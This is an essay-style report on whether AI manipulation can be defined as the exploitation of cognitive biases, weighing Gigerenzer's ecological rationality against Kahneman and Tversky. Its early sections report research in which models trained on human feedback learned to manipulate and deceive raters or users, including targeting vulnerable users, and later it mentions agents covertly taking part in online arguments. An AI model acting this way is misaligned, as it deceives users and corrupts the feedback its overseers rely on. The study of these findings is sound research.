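# The ecological rationality objection to defining manipulation through cognitive biases

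## How AI manipulation came to be defined through cognitive biases

Philosophers commonly regard manipulation as a form of influence that is wrong in itself, though other considerations can outweigh the wrong. Researchers who study manipulation by artificial intelligence need to define it, and several have drawn on psychology to say that a system manipulates people when it exploits their cognitive biases and heuristics. A heuristic is a simple rule for judging or choosing that uses only part of the available information. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment from some standard. In this report, a "bias-exploitation definition" is any definition on which influence is manipulative because it exploits biases or heuristics.

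The ecological rationality objection to such definitions starts from the work of the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues, who hold that a heuristic is rational to the degree that it succeeds in the environment where someone uses it. On that view many heuristics are good tools, and honest speakers rely on them constantly. A doctor who tells a patient that cardiologists agree about a drug wants him to trust the experts and does not expect him to read the trials. If relying on a heuristic is the sign of manipulation, the doctor seems to be manipulating the patient.

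### Why developers need a definition

Developers commonly train chatbots on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's outputs, and the developer fits a reward function to approximate their preferences, then trains the model further to produce outputs that score well on it. The procedure has no built-in way to distinguish answers that are better from answers that only make the rater believe they are better.

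*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) gives an early description of this problem, which it calls "feedback tampering", in which an agent manipulates a human into giving it more positive feedback. One remedy is to let raters mark down manipulative language so that training penalises it, but the paper notes that this depends on raters who can resist the manipulation while rating it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) makes the more general point that, without constraints on their behaviour, systems that learn from human feedback likely have an incentive to win raters' approval by any means possible. Authoritative language is a plausible example, since it may lead raters to approve wrong answers.

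Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what such an incentive can produce. They trained language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings that resembled ordinary chatbot use, and found that the models reliably learned manipulative and deceptive tactics. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. The experiment shows that training can produce manipulation without anyone intending it, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't measure how often chatbots manipulate real people.

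A developer needs a rule that separates acceptable influence from manipulation, in terms that a rater or a program can apply to a piece of text. Forbidding all influence would rule out useful persuasion, since people pay to be persuaded to study harder or lose weight, and tutors have to change their students' beliefs. Williams and Carroll considered further safety training and a second language model that judges the outputs of the first, but both require someone to specify what the model should avoid or what the judge should reject.

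### The three-part definition

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) made an influential attempt at such a rule in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. Most of them worked at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. They found the existing definitions unclear, and a developer would have other reasons to want a new one. One definition they quote treats AI persuasion as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, which includes teaching arithmetic. Another, of AI deception, requires false beliefs, so it leaves out someone who exploits a person's guilt or fear without lying.

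Their own scheme begins with influence in general and divides it into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Persuasion is influence that a person can, at least in theory, resist. Within persuasion they distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation, and they define each as a property of a model's outputs:

| | Rational persuasion | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the user | The output is likely to convince users to form, strengthen or alter beliefs, preferences or behaviours | The same |
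| Means | "relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence" | "exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresenting information" |
| Effect on the user's decision-making | No condition | Likely to subvert or degrade its "cognitive autonomy, quality, and/or integrity" |

The condition on means accounts for most of the contrast. An output can meet this condition either by including a false statistic, even if no bias is involved, or by exploiting a heuristic, even if everything it says is true. In both cases, it must also meet the condition on decision-making. The definition does not mention intention or secrecy, although El-Sayed and colleagues quote with approval an older account on which manipulation is intentional and covert. The omission is convenient for a definition of machine outputs, since a rater has no good way to infer an intention from a message.

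The paper words its definition less consistently than the table suggests. The abstract defines manipulative AI as AI that relies on taking advantage of cognitive biases and heuristics or on misrepresenting information. The diagram of forms of influence and the passage that introduces specific manipulative strategies use similar short versions. All three leave out damage to the user's decision-making. Whether someone applies the full definition or the short one matters a good deal for the objection.

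El-Sayed and colleagues knew that the psychology is contested. In a footnote to their discussion of rationality, they cite Gigerenzer for the claim that, under uncertainty, intuition and experience can often lead to better decisions than complex analysis. They then adopt a common lay understanding of rationality as conscious deliberation in which intuition plays no decisive part. Their definition of manipulation, a page or so later, includes the word "heuristics" without qualification. They also concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice", giving the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and, in the same session, shames the client about his body. That concession is about cases where both kinds of influence occur together, whereas the ecological objection is about whether appealing to a heuristic is manipulative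 at all.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) bases its account on the 2024 framework, and several people worked on both papers. It describes manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or depreciates a person's capacity to reason, and it lists exploiting "cognitive heuristics or biases" as one way to do this, alongside misrepresentation. Exploiting heuristics is therefore a means to the wrong, whereas the short version of the 2024 definition made it the wrong itself, but an evaluator would still look for the same things. Akbulut and colleagues used this account in experiments with 10,101 participants. Their methods are the basis for the manipulation results in Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, the document that describes the model and its safety tests. A dispute about the meaning of "heuristic" therefore bears on what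 a developer reports about its product.

Defining manipulation by its mechanism appeals to developers because they can check a model's outputs against the definition before release and before any user is harmed. Outcomes are a poorer test at that stage because they depend on the user. Advice to count calories, for example, may help one user but endanger another who is already underweight.

### Where the psychology comes from

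*Judgment under uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) illustrates heuristics and biases with the way people judge distance. People judge how far away an object is partly by how sharp it looks. This heuristic has some validity, because the more distant objects in any given scene do look less sharp. But it also produces a predictable error, or bias: people overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on very clear days. People who use the heuristic usually have no reason to notice it or the bias. An estate agent could notice, though, and photograph a house only in the clearest weather so that the sea looked closer than it is. Cases like this make the bias-exploitation definition of manipulation appealing.

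Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky founded the heuristics-and-biases programme, which studies heuristics largely through the errors they produce. They gave people problems with known correct answers and looked for patterns in the mistakes. In one experiment, participants read short personality sketches and estimated the chance that each described an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, which combines background frequencies with new evidence, the two sets of participants should have given very different odds, but their answers were essentially the same. Even when a sketch contained no relevant information, people answered 50%, whatever the proportions. In another experiment, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated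 the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. Tversky and Kahneman wrote at the outset that heuristics are in general "quite useful, but sometimes they lead to severe and systematic errors". They explained that people can judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, because examples of common things usually do come to mind more easily. They did not find it surprising that people keep using such rules despite occasional errors.

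Ecological rationality emphasises success and the environments that make it possible. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, complain that in the 1970s "heuristic" came to mean the reason why people are not smart, because virtually every experiment in the older programme aimed to catch people violating some law of logic or probability. Their own approach is to write a heuristic down as an exact procedure and test it against more complex methods. Take-the-best, for example, decides which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. It goes through the available cues (whether the city has a major-league football team, say), starting with the one that most often gives the right answer. At the first cue that favours one city, it picks that city and ignores the remaining cues. Averaged over 20 studies, take-the-best predicted new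 cases more accurately than multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the cues together, and it looked up an average of 2.4 cues to regression's 7.7. Regression fitted the original data more closely, but partly by fitting noise, which does not recur in new cases. Gigerenzer and Brighton ask which environments suit which rule, and do not conclude that simple rules always win. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry, the early comparisons left out standard machine-learning methods, some of which later performed just as well as take-the-best.

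The heuristics-and-biases and ecological rationality programmes both accept that heuristics are biased, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. They disagree about whether a bias is necessarily a sign of irrationality, which depends on the standard used to judge rationality. The definition of AI manipulation took its vocabulary from the heuristics-and-biases programme. El-Sayed and colleagues adopt a definition of cognitive bias as "systematic and predictable errors in judgement that result from reliance on heuristics", which is close to Tversky and Kahneman's own language. But El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation leaves out Tversky and Kahneman's point that the same heuristics usually serve people well.

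Defaults show how much the two vocabularies can differ. El-Sayed and colleagues' 2024 map of persuasive mechanisms places default rules next to anchoring and decoys, under a heading they rate as an intermediate risk of harm to the user's decision-making. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists following an applicable default, unless there is some apparent reason not to, among the heuristics that Gigerenzer's school studies as potentially effective ways to decide. A person who keeps the setting that a competent engineer chose may be deciding well, even though the engineer has influenced him through a heuristic. If heuristics are often sound, it is unclear whether their use can mark an influence as illegitimate.

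## What the objection says and which readings of the definition it defeats

Suppose a man who has had a heart attack asks an AI health assistant whether he still needs his statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The assistant correctly answers that cardiologists overwhelmingly recommend statins for patients like him, and he keeps taking the drug. He hasn't read the trials and couldn't judge them if he did, so he uses a heuristic, roughly "if the experts on a question agree, believe them". He relies on a single cue, the experts' agreement, and ignores all other information about statins.

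Most people would call this good advice. According to the ecological rationality objection, a bias-exploitation definition makes it manipulation:

1. On a bias-exploitation definition, a message that influences someone by exploiting a heuristic is manipulative.
2. Honest persuasion often influences people through heuristics, as the health assistant does.
3. To influence someone through a heuristic is to exploit it.
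4. So, on a bias-exploitation definition, honest persuasion is often manipulative.

Honest persuasion is not manipulative, so anyone who accepts all three premises must reject the definition. Premise 1 only restates the short version of the definition.

Premise 2 is hard to deny, because nobody can check more than a fraction of what doctors, lawyers and engineers tell them. Showing the man the trials would not help. El-Sayed and colleagues note that arguments in technical language the audience can't understand are not rational persuasion, and veer towards manipulation. For this patient, expert agreement may be the best evidence the assistant can offer. El-Sayed and colleagues also seem to have such agreement in mind when they let rational persuasion draw on "other forms of trustworthy evidence". If premise 3 is true, the assistant's one sentence is both rational persuasion and manipulation.

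Premise 3 is the weak point. Exploiting a friend's generosity involves more than benefiting from it, and a defender of the definition can say that exploiting a heuristic likewise involves more than using it. The defender then has to explain what else it involves.

### Klenk's version

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, makes a similar objection to the related idea that manipulation is influence that bypasses rationality, which he takes to mean bypassing conscious deliberation. He argues that this criterion misses some manipulation, such as peer pressure and charm, and includes influences that are not manipulative.

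One of Klenk's examples is testimony. People often accept what they are told because they consider the source credible, without much conscious reasoning. Another is the recognition heuristic, by which a person who has heard of only one of two cities guesses that it is the larger. Klenk follows Gigerenzer and Goldstein in holding that this is rational where recognition correlates with what the person wants to know. He concludes that triggering the availability heuristic, which judges how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, need not be manipulative either. But his condition concerns recognition, so the case for availability needs its own evidence.

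Testimony and recognition are equally good counterexamples to a bias-exploitation definition if exploiting a heuristic just means triggering it. But the bypassing criterion and the bias-exploitation definition can be repaired in different ways. A defender of the bypassing criterion can broaden "rationality" until sensible trust counts as rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) considers a similar repair for emotional appeals and objects that if only some of them are rational, we still need to know which ones, which the criterion was supposed to determine. Broadening "rationality" doesn't help a bias-exploitation definition, which refers to heuristics directly. Its defender can instead narrow "exploit", and the word "bias" already suggests that something has gone wrong. Klenk's argument against the bypassing criterion does not rule out this narrower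 definition.

Another of Klenk's arguments does apply here. He warns that a definition that joins several criteria with "or" will be too broad if any one of them is, because an influence needs to meet only one. El-Sayed and colleagues' condition on means has this form, since it covers exploiting biases and heuristics *or* misrepresenting information. The health assistant misrepresents nothing, but it still meets the condition if it has exploited a heuristic. Only a condition joined with "and" could narrow the definition.

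### Four readings of "exploits a bias"

There are at least four things that exploiting a bias could mean:

- Trigger reading: the message triggers a heuristic.
- Fallibility reading: the message triggers a heuristic that sometimes errs.
- Error reading: the message triggers a heuristic that errs in this case.
- Dependence reading: the message works because the heuristic errs in this case.

The error and dependence readings lead to different conclusions when honest advice turns out to be wrong. If cardiologists were mistaken about statins, the man's heuristic would have led him to a false belief, so on the error reading the assistant would have exploited a bias. But it would be odd to say that the message worked *because* the heuristic erred. A rough test for dependence is whether messages of that kind would still be worth sending if the heuristic never erred. Honest reports of medical consensus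 would still be worth sending, and patients would have even more reason to listen to them.

Two invented cases from online shopping help to compare the readings. One shop truthfully tells customers that most of them choose the two-year warranty, which triggers the heuristic of doing what most people do. Another shop displays a timer showing that a discount ends in ten minutes, which triggers the heuristic of acting quickly when an offer is about to run out. But the timer restarts for every visitor, and the discount never ends. In the table, a heuristic counts as erring when it leads someone to a false belief or to a choice that serves them badly, though other standards are possible.

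| Does the message exploit a bias? | Health assistant cites a real consensus | Shop says truthfully what most customers choose | Shop shows a fake countdown timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger reading | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fallibility reading | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Error reading | No, provided the experts are right | Only with customers whom the warranty doesn't suit | Yes |
| Dependence reading | No, even if the experts are wrong | Not usually, but yes if the shop targets customers whom the warranty doesn't suit | Yes |

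Some researchers use language very close to the trigger reading. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a study of language-model agents that covertly took part in live online arguments, describes epistemic manipulation as "the structured activation of predictable inferential shortcuts". El-Sayed and colleagues class social conformity pressure as a manipulative strategy, and they count "statements about what most other people do" as a form of it. They don't add that the statement has to be false or unhelpful, so the shop's true figure about warranties would qualify. Elsewhere they come closer to the dependence reading, saying that arranging someone's choices is manipulative when, for example, it takes advantage of biases to conceal or distract from the most relevant information.

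The fake timer counts as exploiting a bias on every reading, but it gives little support for defining manipulation through biases. It misrepresents the offer, so a definition that mentioned only misrepresentation would cover it too. A message that exploits a bias using only true statements would better support the bias clause.

Gigerenzer himself gives an example in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015), which describes the letters and pamphlets that encourage women to attend breast cancer screening. They often say that early detection reduces deaths from breast cancer by 20%. By his figures, screening reduces deaths over ten years from about 5 in 1,000 women to 4 in 1,000. That is a reduction of a fifth, but the benefit is one woman in a thousand, and he writes that the 20% figure "exploits people's statistical illiteracy". On the dependence reading, "exploits" is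 the right word. If every reader worked out what 20% meant in absolute terms, it would impress them no more than "1 in 1,000" does, and there would be little reason to use it instead.

### A strong objection and a weak one

Research on ecological rationality supports a strong and a weak objection. The strong objection is that most so-called biases are not errors, so a manipulator has few errors to exploit. The weak objection is that, although people make plenty of errors, honest and dishonest influence work through the same heuristics, so the psychological mechanism alone doesn't determine whether an influence is manipulative.

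Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, comes close to the strong objection when he writes that many supposed biases are "marks of intelligence rather than irrationality". In his 2015 paper, he argues this in detail about framing, the effect of describing the same facts in different words. El-Sayed and colleagues include framing in their map of persuasive mechanisms, with survival and mortality rates as an example. A doctor can tell a patient that 90% of people are alive five years after an operation, or that 10% are dead. On the usual view, the two statements have the same content, so patients who respond to them differently are making a mistake.

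Gigerenzer replies that the choice of words carries information. In an experiment by Sher and McKenzie, participants saw a full glass of water and an empty one. The experimenter asked them to pour half the water into the empty glass and then place the "half-empty" glass at the edge of the table. Most moved the glass that had been full, because they took the phrase to refer to its past. Wording can also carry information about surgery. To decide well, the patient needs to know how many people survive *without* the operation, and neither statement includes that figure. When McKenzie and Nelson had participants choose how to describe an outcome, 80–94% chose the survival wording if fewer patients survived without the surgery, and a smaller share chose it if more did. A patient who hears "90% survive" can therefore reasonably guess that the operation improves the odds. Gigerenzer adds that a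 review of 40 framing studies found an effect for surgery, but none for medication or immunisation, and none where the decisions were real.

The evidence doesn't show that most biases can be explained away like this. If it did, even the error and dependence readings would have little to apply to. The patient's guess is sound only when speakers fit their words to the facts, and a system trained to win consent could say "90% survive" whatever the alternative. Gigerenzer says he isn't arguing that people never make errors, and he gives the screening letters as an example of people exploiting one. He also calls his 2024 account the view of a contestant in the dispute. Some of his points there concern single findings. For instance, he and his colleagues tried to replicate a famous experiment on how often people think letters occur in words, and found no systematic availability bias. By his account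 nobody else has tried to replicate it, so the result casts doubt on that experiment more than on the idea that people misjudge frequencies.

The weak objection doesn't depend on Gigerenzer being right in this dispute, since Tversky and Kahneman also thought that heuristics usually work. The patient reasons identically whether the honest health assistant reports a real medical consensus or a dishonest one invents a consensus in favour of a useless supplement. He hears that the experts agree, trusts them and acts. A definition based only on what happens in his mind must therefore treat the two messages alike. Either both exploit a heuristic, and the honest assistant is a manipulator, or neither does, and the bias clause fails to count the dishonest one as a manipulator. El-Sayed and colleagues accept much the same point about trust, writing that it makes people more receptive to rational arguments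 and that someone can also use it to manipulate them.

This defeats the trigger reading. It also defeats the fallibility reading, because a rule that leaves out information will go wrong wherever that information matters, so "heuristics that sometimes err" describes all heuristics. Fallibility also doesn't distinguish heuristics from careful deliberation, which sometimes errs too.

The objection does not defeat the error and dependence readings, because on both it matters whether the heuristic gets the particular case right, which is a fact about the world as well as about the patient's mind. But the error reading makes manipulation depend on luck. On this reading, a doctor who sincerely reports a consensus becomes a manipulator if the consensus later proves wrong, and someone who invents a consensus about a drug that happens to work has not exploited a bias, though he has misrepresented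 the facts.

The dependence reading handles the three cases best, but it is hard to apply. A rater must know both the right answer and why the message was effective, and often neither is visible in the text. So developers lose much of the advantage of being able to check outputs before release.

### Whether the condition on decision-making rescues the definition

Defenders of El-Sayed and colleagues might reply that the full definition also requires likely damage to the autonomy or quality of the user's decision-making. This is a better reply than pointing to the footnote that cites Gigerenzer, which doesn't explain when using a heuristic amounts to exploiting it. The health assistant doesn't seem to cause either kind of damage. The man would probably decide worse if he ignored the cardiologists and relied on his own reading of the trials. He has let others do some of his thinking, but this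 doesn't seem to harm his autonomy as El-Sayed and colleagues describe it. They describe such harm as damage to people's ability to make decisions informed by "reason, facts, or other trustworthy information", and a real consensus is trustworthy information. On this interpretation, the assistant isn't manipulative under the full definition, and the objection defeats only the short versions, such as the one in the paper's abstract.

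This reply works only if exploiting a heuristic doesn't by itself degrade a decision, and the paper isn't consistent about that. Its account of how manipulation harms a person's decision process includes cases where someone's rational abilities are bypassed or countered, and also cases where their biases and heuristics are "exploited in other ways". If exploiting a heuristic already degrades a decision, any output that meets the condition on means also meets the condition on decision-making. The extra condition then excludes nothing, and the health assistant again counts as a manipulator on the trigger reading.

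So the defender should insist that the conditions are independent. But then it's unclear what the words about biases and heuristics contribute. If the definition dropped the condition on means and called an output manipulative whenever it is likely to persuade people in ways that degrade their decision-making, it would give the same results in all three cases. The health assistant would still not be manipulative, the fake timer still would be, and the warranty figure would still depend on whether it leads customers to choose badly.

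The deleted words would matter only where a message degrades someone's decision without exploiting a bias or misrepresenting anything. Nagging may be an example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes it among the tactics that people could reasonably call manipulation. A companion chatbot might ask a user forty times to renew his subscription, telling him nothing false, until he gives in because he is tired of refusing. If wearing him down doesn't count as exploiting a bias, the condition on means wrongly excludes the case. If it does count, "bias" is so broad that the condition excludes hardly anything.

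The bias clause may still be useful to a rater who has to judge whether a message degrades decision-making, because it gives them a list of things to check for, such as decoys, anchors and appeals to the majority. But a message can use one of these without degrading decision-making, so on this view, finding that a message relies on a heuristic would only be a reason to look more closely.

Akbulut and colleagues moved in this direction in 2026 by treating the exploitation of heuristics as only one way to circumvent someone's capacity to reason. Under that wording, a message can use a heuristic without being manipulative. However, "circumvents" is close to "bypasses", so the wording is open to Klenk's counterexample of testimony, since the man with the statin never reasoned about the trials. Akbulut and colleagues can reply that rational persuasion, as they describe it, only has to *allow*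 reflective deliberation, and the man was free to ask for the studies. To circumvent his reasoning, the assistant would have had to prevent or discourage him from using it.

Either way, the definition now depends on judging whether a message has made someone's reasoning worse. Several philosophers have proposed accounts of this type. Hanna, for example, suggests that at least some manipulation uses nonrational means that worsen a person's deliberation, and Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there are many notions of reason, including objective, strategic, moral and ecological ones, and that these accounts are difficult to evaluate without knowing which is meant. The choice can change whether a message counts as having made someone's reasoning worse. Suppose an assistant tells a patient that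 90% of people survive an operation, and he agrees to it, though he would have refused if he had heard that 10% die. The wording has distorted his decision if the standard is logical consistency, but it may have improved his decision if the standard is ecological, because it let him infer that patients do worse without the operation.

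## Deciding when a shortcut counts as an error

Under the readings of the definition that survive the objection, a message exploits a bias only if someone's heuristic produces an error. Applying the definition therefore requires a standard of error, and psychologists have mainly used two. By the consistency standard, people err when their judgments break the rules of logic or probability, or when their choices change although nothing relevant has changed. By the accuracy standard, people err when their way of judging works less well, in the environment where they use it, than another way available to them.

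Consistency is easier to test than accuracy because the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. A developer could show half its users an offer with a box already ticked and the other half the same offer with the box empty. If the two halves choose differently, the tick has changed some people's choices, and by the consistency standard those people made a mistake. To apply the accuracy standard, the developer would have to find out which choice was better for those people.

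### The Linda problem

The best-known evidence of inconsistency comes from a short sketch that Kahneman and Tversky gave to participants. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants had to say which of two statements was more probable:

- A: Linda works as a bank teller.
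- B: Linda works as a bank teller and also takes part in the feminist movement.

Most chose B. But every bank teller who is active in the feminist movement is also a bank teller, so B can't be more probable than A. Under the conjunction rule, the probability that two things are both true is never greater than the probability that one of them is. Choosing B seems to break the rule whatever Linda does for a living. Kahneman and Tversky explained the choice by the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how probable something is by how well it fits a description or stereotype. The sketch fits a feminist bank teller better than it fits a bank teller.

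Gigerenzer and several other researchers replied that the participants may have answered a different question. Boudry, Vlerick and McKay (2014), in *Can evolution get us off the hook?*, explain this reply using the ordinary rules of conversation. "Probable" can mean "plausible" or "supported by the evidence" as well as "mathematically probable". Listeners also assume that a speaker gives them information because it is relevant, and Linda's character is irrelevant to a purely mathematical question. Some participants may even have taken A to mean that Linda is a bank teller who is *not* active in the feminist movement. On that reading, B can easily be more probable than A, and choosing it breaks no rule of probability.

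Experimenters can remove much of the ambiguity by asking about frequencies. They might describe a hundred women who fit the sketch, then ask how many are bank tellers and how many are bank tellers active in the feminist movement, since "how many" can't mean "how plausible". Hertwig and Gigerenzer found that people followed the conjunction rule when the question took this form, or when an extra question gave the description a purpose. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman later found that the error sometimes persisted with frequencies.

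People may do better on the frequency version for either of two reasons. The new wording may clarify what the experimenter is asking, in which case the original participants made no error. Or it may help people see that one group lies inside the other, in which case the original participants did make an error, which the new wording prevents. The improvement alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

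Either way, the conjunction rule still holds, and people can lose money by breaking it. Suppose a travel insurer sells one policy that pays out if the airline cancels a flight for any reason, and another that pays out only if a strike causes the cancellation. A customer who would pay more for the strike policy can't say he misunderstood the word "probable", because he is offering more money for less cover. If the insurer described strikes vividly in order to charge more for the narrower policy, it would be exploiting a bias even on the dependence reading, which requires that the message work because the heuristic produces an error.

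### The exchange of 1996

The argument about Linda was part of a wider dispute. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), Gigerenzer claimed that most so-called errors in probabilistic reasoning don't violate probability theory. Part of his case was philosophical. Frequentist statisticians define probability as long-run frequency and refuse to assign a probability to a single event, such as Linda's being a bank teller. If they are right, no answer about Linda can violate the theory. He also argued from experiments that the errors disappear when researchers ask about frequencies and make clear that they sampled at random.

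In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) replied that Gigerenzer had misdescribed their work. They had always said that heuristics are often useful, and in 1983 they had reported that stating problems in frequencies largely eliminates conjunction errors. Their best argument was that most of their findings don't depend on how anyone interprets probability. Only two of the twelve biases in their 1974 article concerned subjective probability. In one experiment, the number on a wheel of fortune influenced people's estimates of the share of African countries in the United Nations. The correct figure was a matter of public record, so the participants had failed by the accuracy standard under any interpretation of probability.

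They also gave evidence that frequencies don't prevent every error. In an experiment by Gluck and Bower, participants diagnosed 250 patients from patterns of four symptoms and learned after each guess whether they were right. One disease was three times as common as the other. Participants then estimated how often patients with a given symptom had the rare disease. Although they had seen the frequencies case by case, they answered as if the two diseases were equally common.

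The two sides disagreed about what one experiment had found. Gigerenzer and two colleagues repeated the engineer and lawyer study, but let participants draw the personality sketches from an urn so that they could see the sampling was random. Gigerenzer concluded that the neglect of background frequencies largely disappeared. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that for all six informative sketches, the answers still departed from Bayes' rule in the direction that representativeness predicts, by 6.6% to 15.5%. Both descriptions can be true, since an error can shrink a great deal and remain systematic. Kahneman and Tversky concluded from the literature that people generally give stated background frequencies too little weight but don't ignore them, which is milder than their claim in the 1970s that man "is not Bayesian at all".

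Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, denied claiming that frequencies make every illusion disappear and said he had tested models of when frequency judgments are valid. His stronger argument, about norms, was that researchers can't show someone made an error just by applying a rule of probability to the numbers in a problem. They first have to work out whether the rule fits the situation. Doctors, for instance, sometimes disregard how common a disease is in the whole population when they interpret a test. This isn't necessarily bad reasoning, since patients mostly come to a clinic because they have symptoms, and the population figure may be the wrong place to start.

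He also complained that heuristics such as representativeness are so vague that they "explain everything and nothing". Kahneman and Tversky answered that researchers can measure representativeness. They had asked one group to rank occupations by how well a person's description fitted each, and another to rank the same occupations by how probable each was for that person. The two rankings were nearly identical. This is good evidence that people were judging probability by resemblance in that task, but it doesn't let us predict which heuristic people will use in a new one. Raters of AI messages would face the same difficulty, because it is hard to check whether a message "exploits representativeness" without some account of when people rely on representativeness.

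The philosophers Richard Samuels, Stephen Stich and Michael Bishop argue in *Ending the Rationality Wars* (2002) that the core positions conflict much less than the rhetoric suggests. *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky* similarly concludes that Gigerenzer's main point is less extreme than his opponents claimed. On this account, he accepts that norms exist for judging single events and objects only that researchers have assumed what those norms are without arguing for them.

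The two sides could agree on much about an experiment in which 160 gynaecologists had to work out how likely a woman is to have breast cancer if her screening mammogram is positive. Only 21% answered correctly when given the information as conditional probabilities, such as the chance of a positive result given cancer. After they learned to translate these into natural frequencies, which are counts of women with and without cancer who test positive, 87% did. Gigerenzer takes this as evidence that people can reason well when information comes in a suitable form. But the wrong answers were still errors, and anyone who chose the harder form on purpose could expect them. For a definition of manipulation, it matters little whether the mind or the format is to blame.

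The consistency standard has a further weakness that neither side needed to discuss, because their debate was about reasoning rather than deception. A patient who reads about an invented clinical trial may revise his beliefs exactly as Bayes' rule requires, so that they remain consistent, and still end up certain of something false. The standard can therefore count harmless reactions as errors while failing to identify people who have been completely misled.

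### The recognition heuristic and the mathematics of accuracy

The accuracy standard starts from how often a rule gives the right answer. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, apply it to the recognition heuristic, in which people who recognise only one of two objects pick that one, as in Klenk's example of city sizes. They asked roughly a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two-thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego, compared with all of the Germans, about half of whom had never heard of San Antonio.

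The sample is tiny, but there is a mathematical explanation of how ignorance could help. It uses cue validity, which is how often following a cue gives the right answer when someone can use it in a given environment. When the cue is recognition, Goldstein and Gigerenzer call this the recognition validity. To calculate it, they take every pair in which a person recognises exactly one object. If the heuristic gives the right answer in R of these pairs and the wrong answer in W, the recognition validity is R / (R + W).

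Their formula for the heuristic's expected accuracy is:

f(n) = α · 2n(N − n) / [N(N − 1)] + ½ · (N − n)(N − n − 1) / [N(N − 1)] + β · n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

- N is the number of objects in the set, such as the 100 largest German cities.
- n is the number of those objects that the person recognises.
- α (alpha) is the recognition validity.
- β (beta) is the knowledge validity, the chance of a correct answer when the person recognises both objects and has to rely on what else he knows.
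- f(n) is the proportion of correct answers he can expect over all possible pairs.

The formula multiplies the share of each kind of pair by the chance of getting that kind right, then adds the results. Goldstein and Gigerenzer illustrate it with three sisters in Paris who must take a test on the 100 largest German cities. The youngest has never heard of any of them. The middle sister recognises 50, with a recognition validity of 0.8. The eldest recognises all 100. Both older sisters have a knowledge validity of 0.6. A hundred cities make 4,950 pairs, and the middle sister's test works out like this:

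| What she recognises | Number of pairs | Chance of a correct answer | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One city of the two | 2,500 | 0.8 | 2,000 |
| Neither city | 1,225 | 0.5 | 612.5 |
| Both cities | 1,225 | 0.6 | 735 |
| All pairs | 4,950 | | 3,347.5 |

The middle sister can expect to get about 67.6% right. The youngest guesses every time and gets 50%. The eldest gets 60%, less than the middle sister although she knows more, because she recognises every city and so must rely on her other knowledge instead of recognition, the more reliable cue. Goldstein and Gigerenzer show that this "less-is-more effect" must occur whenever α is greater than β and both stay the same as n changes. It also appeared when they let the validities vary. In a computer simulation of someone learning German city names, a program that knew two useful facts about each of the 83 cities in the test scored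 lower when it recognised all of them than when it recognised only 23.

The middle sister's advantage comes from her environment. If the names she had overheard were no more likely to belong to large cities than to small ones, α would be 0.5, and the same calculation would give her only about 52.5%, while the eldest would still get 60%. The middle sister would be reasoning exactly as before, but her rule would now work poorly.

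Recognition validity varies a good deal. Goldstein and Gigerenzer surveyed 20 people in Berlin and found average validities of 0.95 for the populations of the largest Indian cities but only 0.64 for the sizes of the largest seas. They also traced where the validity comes from. For German cities, the number of *Chicago Tribune* articles mentioning a city had a correlation of 0.70 with its population and 0.79 with the proportion of Chicago residents who recognised it. The correlation between recognition and population was lower, at 0.60. Recognition followed newspaper coverage more closely than size, so people tended not to recognise large cities that the newspapers seldom mentioned, such as Essen and Dortmund. For the same reason, advertisers can pay for recognition without improving a product.

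### Whether people use the heuristic

A rule can be accurate without anyone using it. In a first test, 22 students at the University of Chicago judged which of two German cities was larger, for a series of pairs. When they recognised only one of the two, they chose it 90% of the time on average. But a person who recognises a city often knows other things about it that also suggest it is large, so someone who weighed everything might make the same choices.

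A second experiment dealt with part of this problem. Goldstein and Gigerenzer taught 21 students that German cities with a major-league football team are usually larger than those without, and that certain well-known cities have no team. The students then had to choose between one of these cities and one they had never heard of. Since the unknown city might have a team, this information favoured it, but the students chose the city they recognised in 273 of 296 cases.

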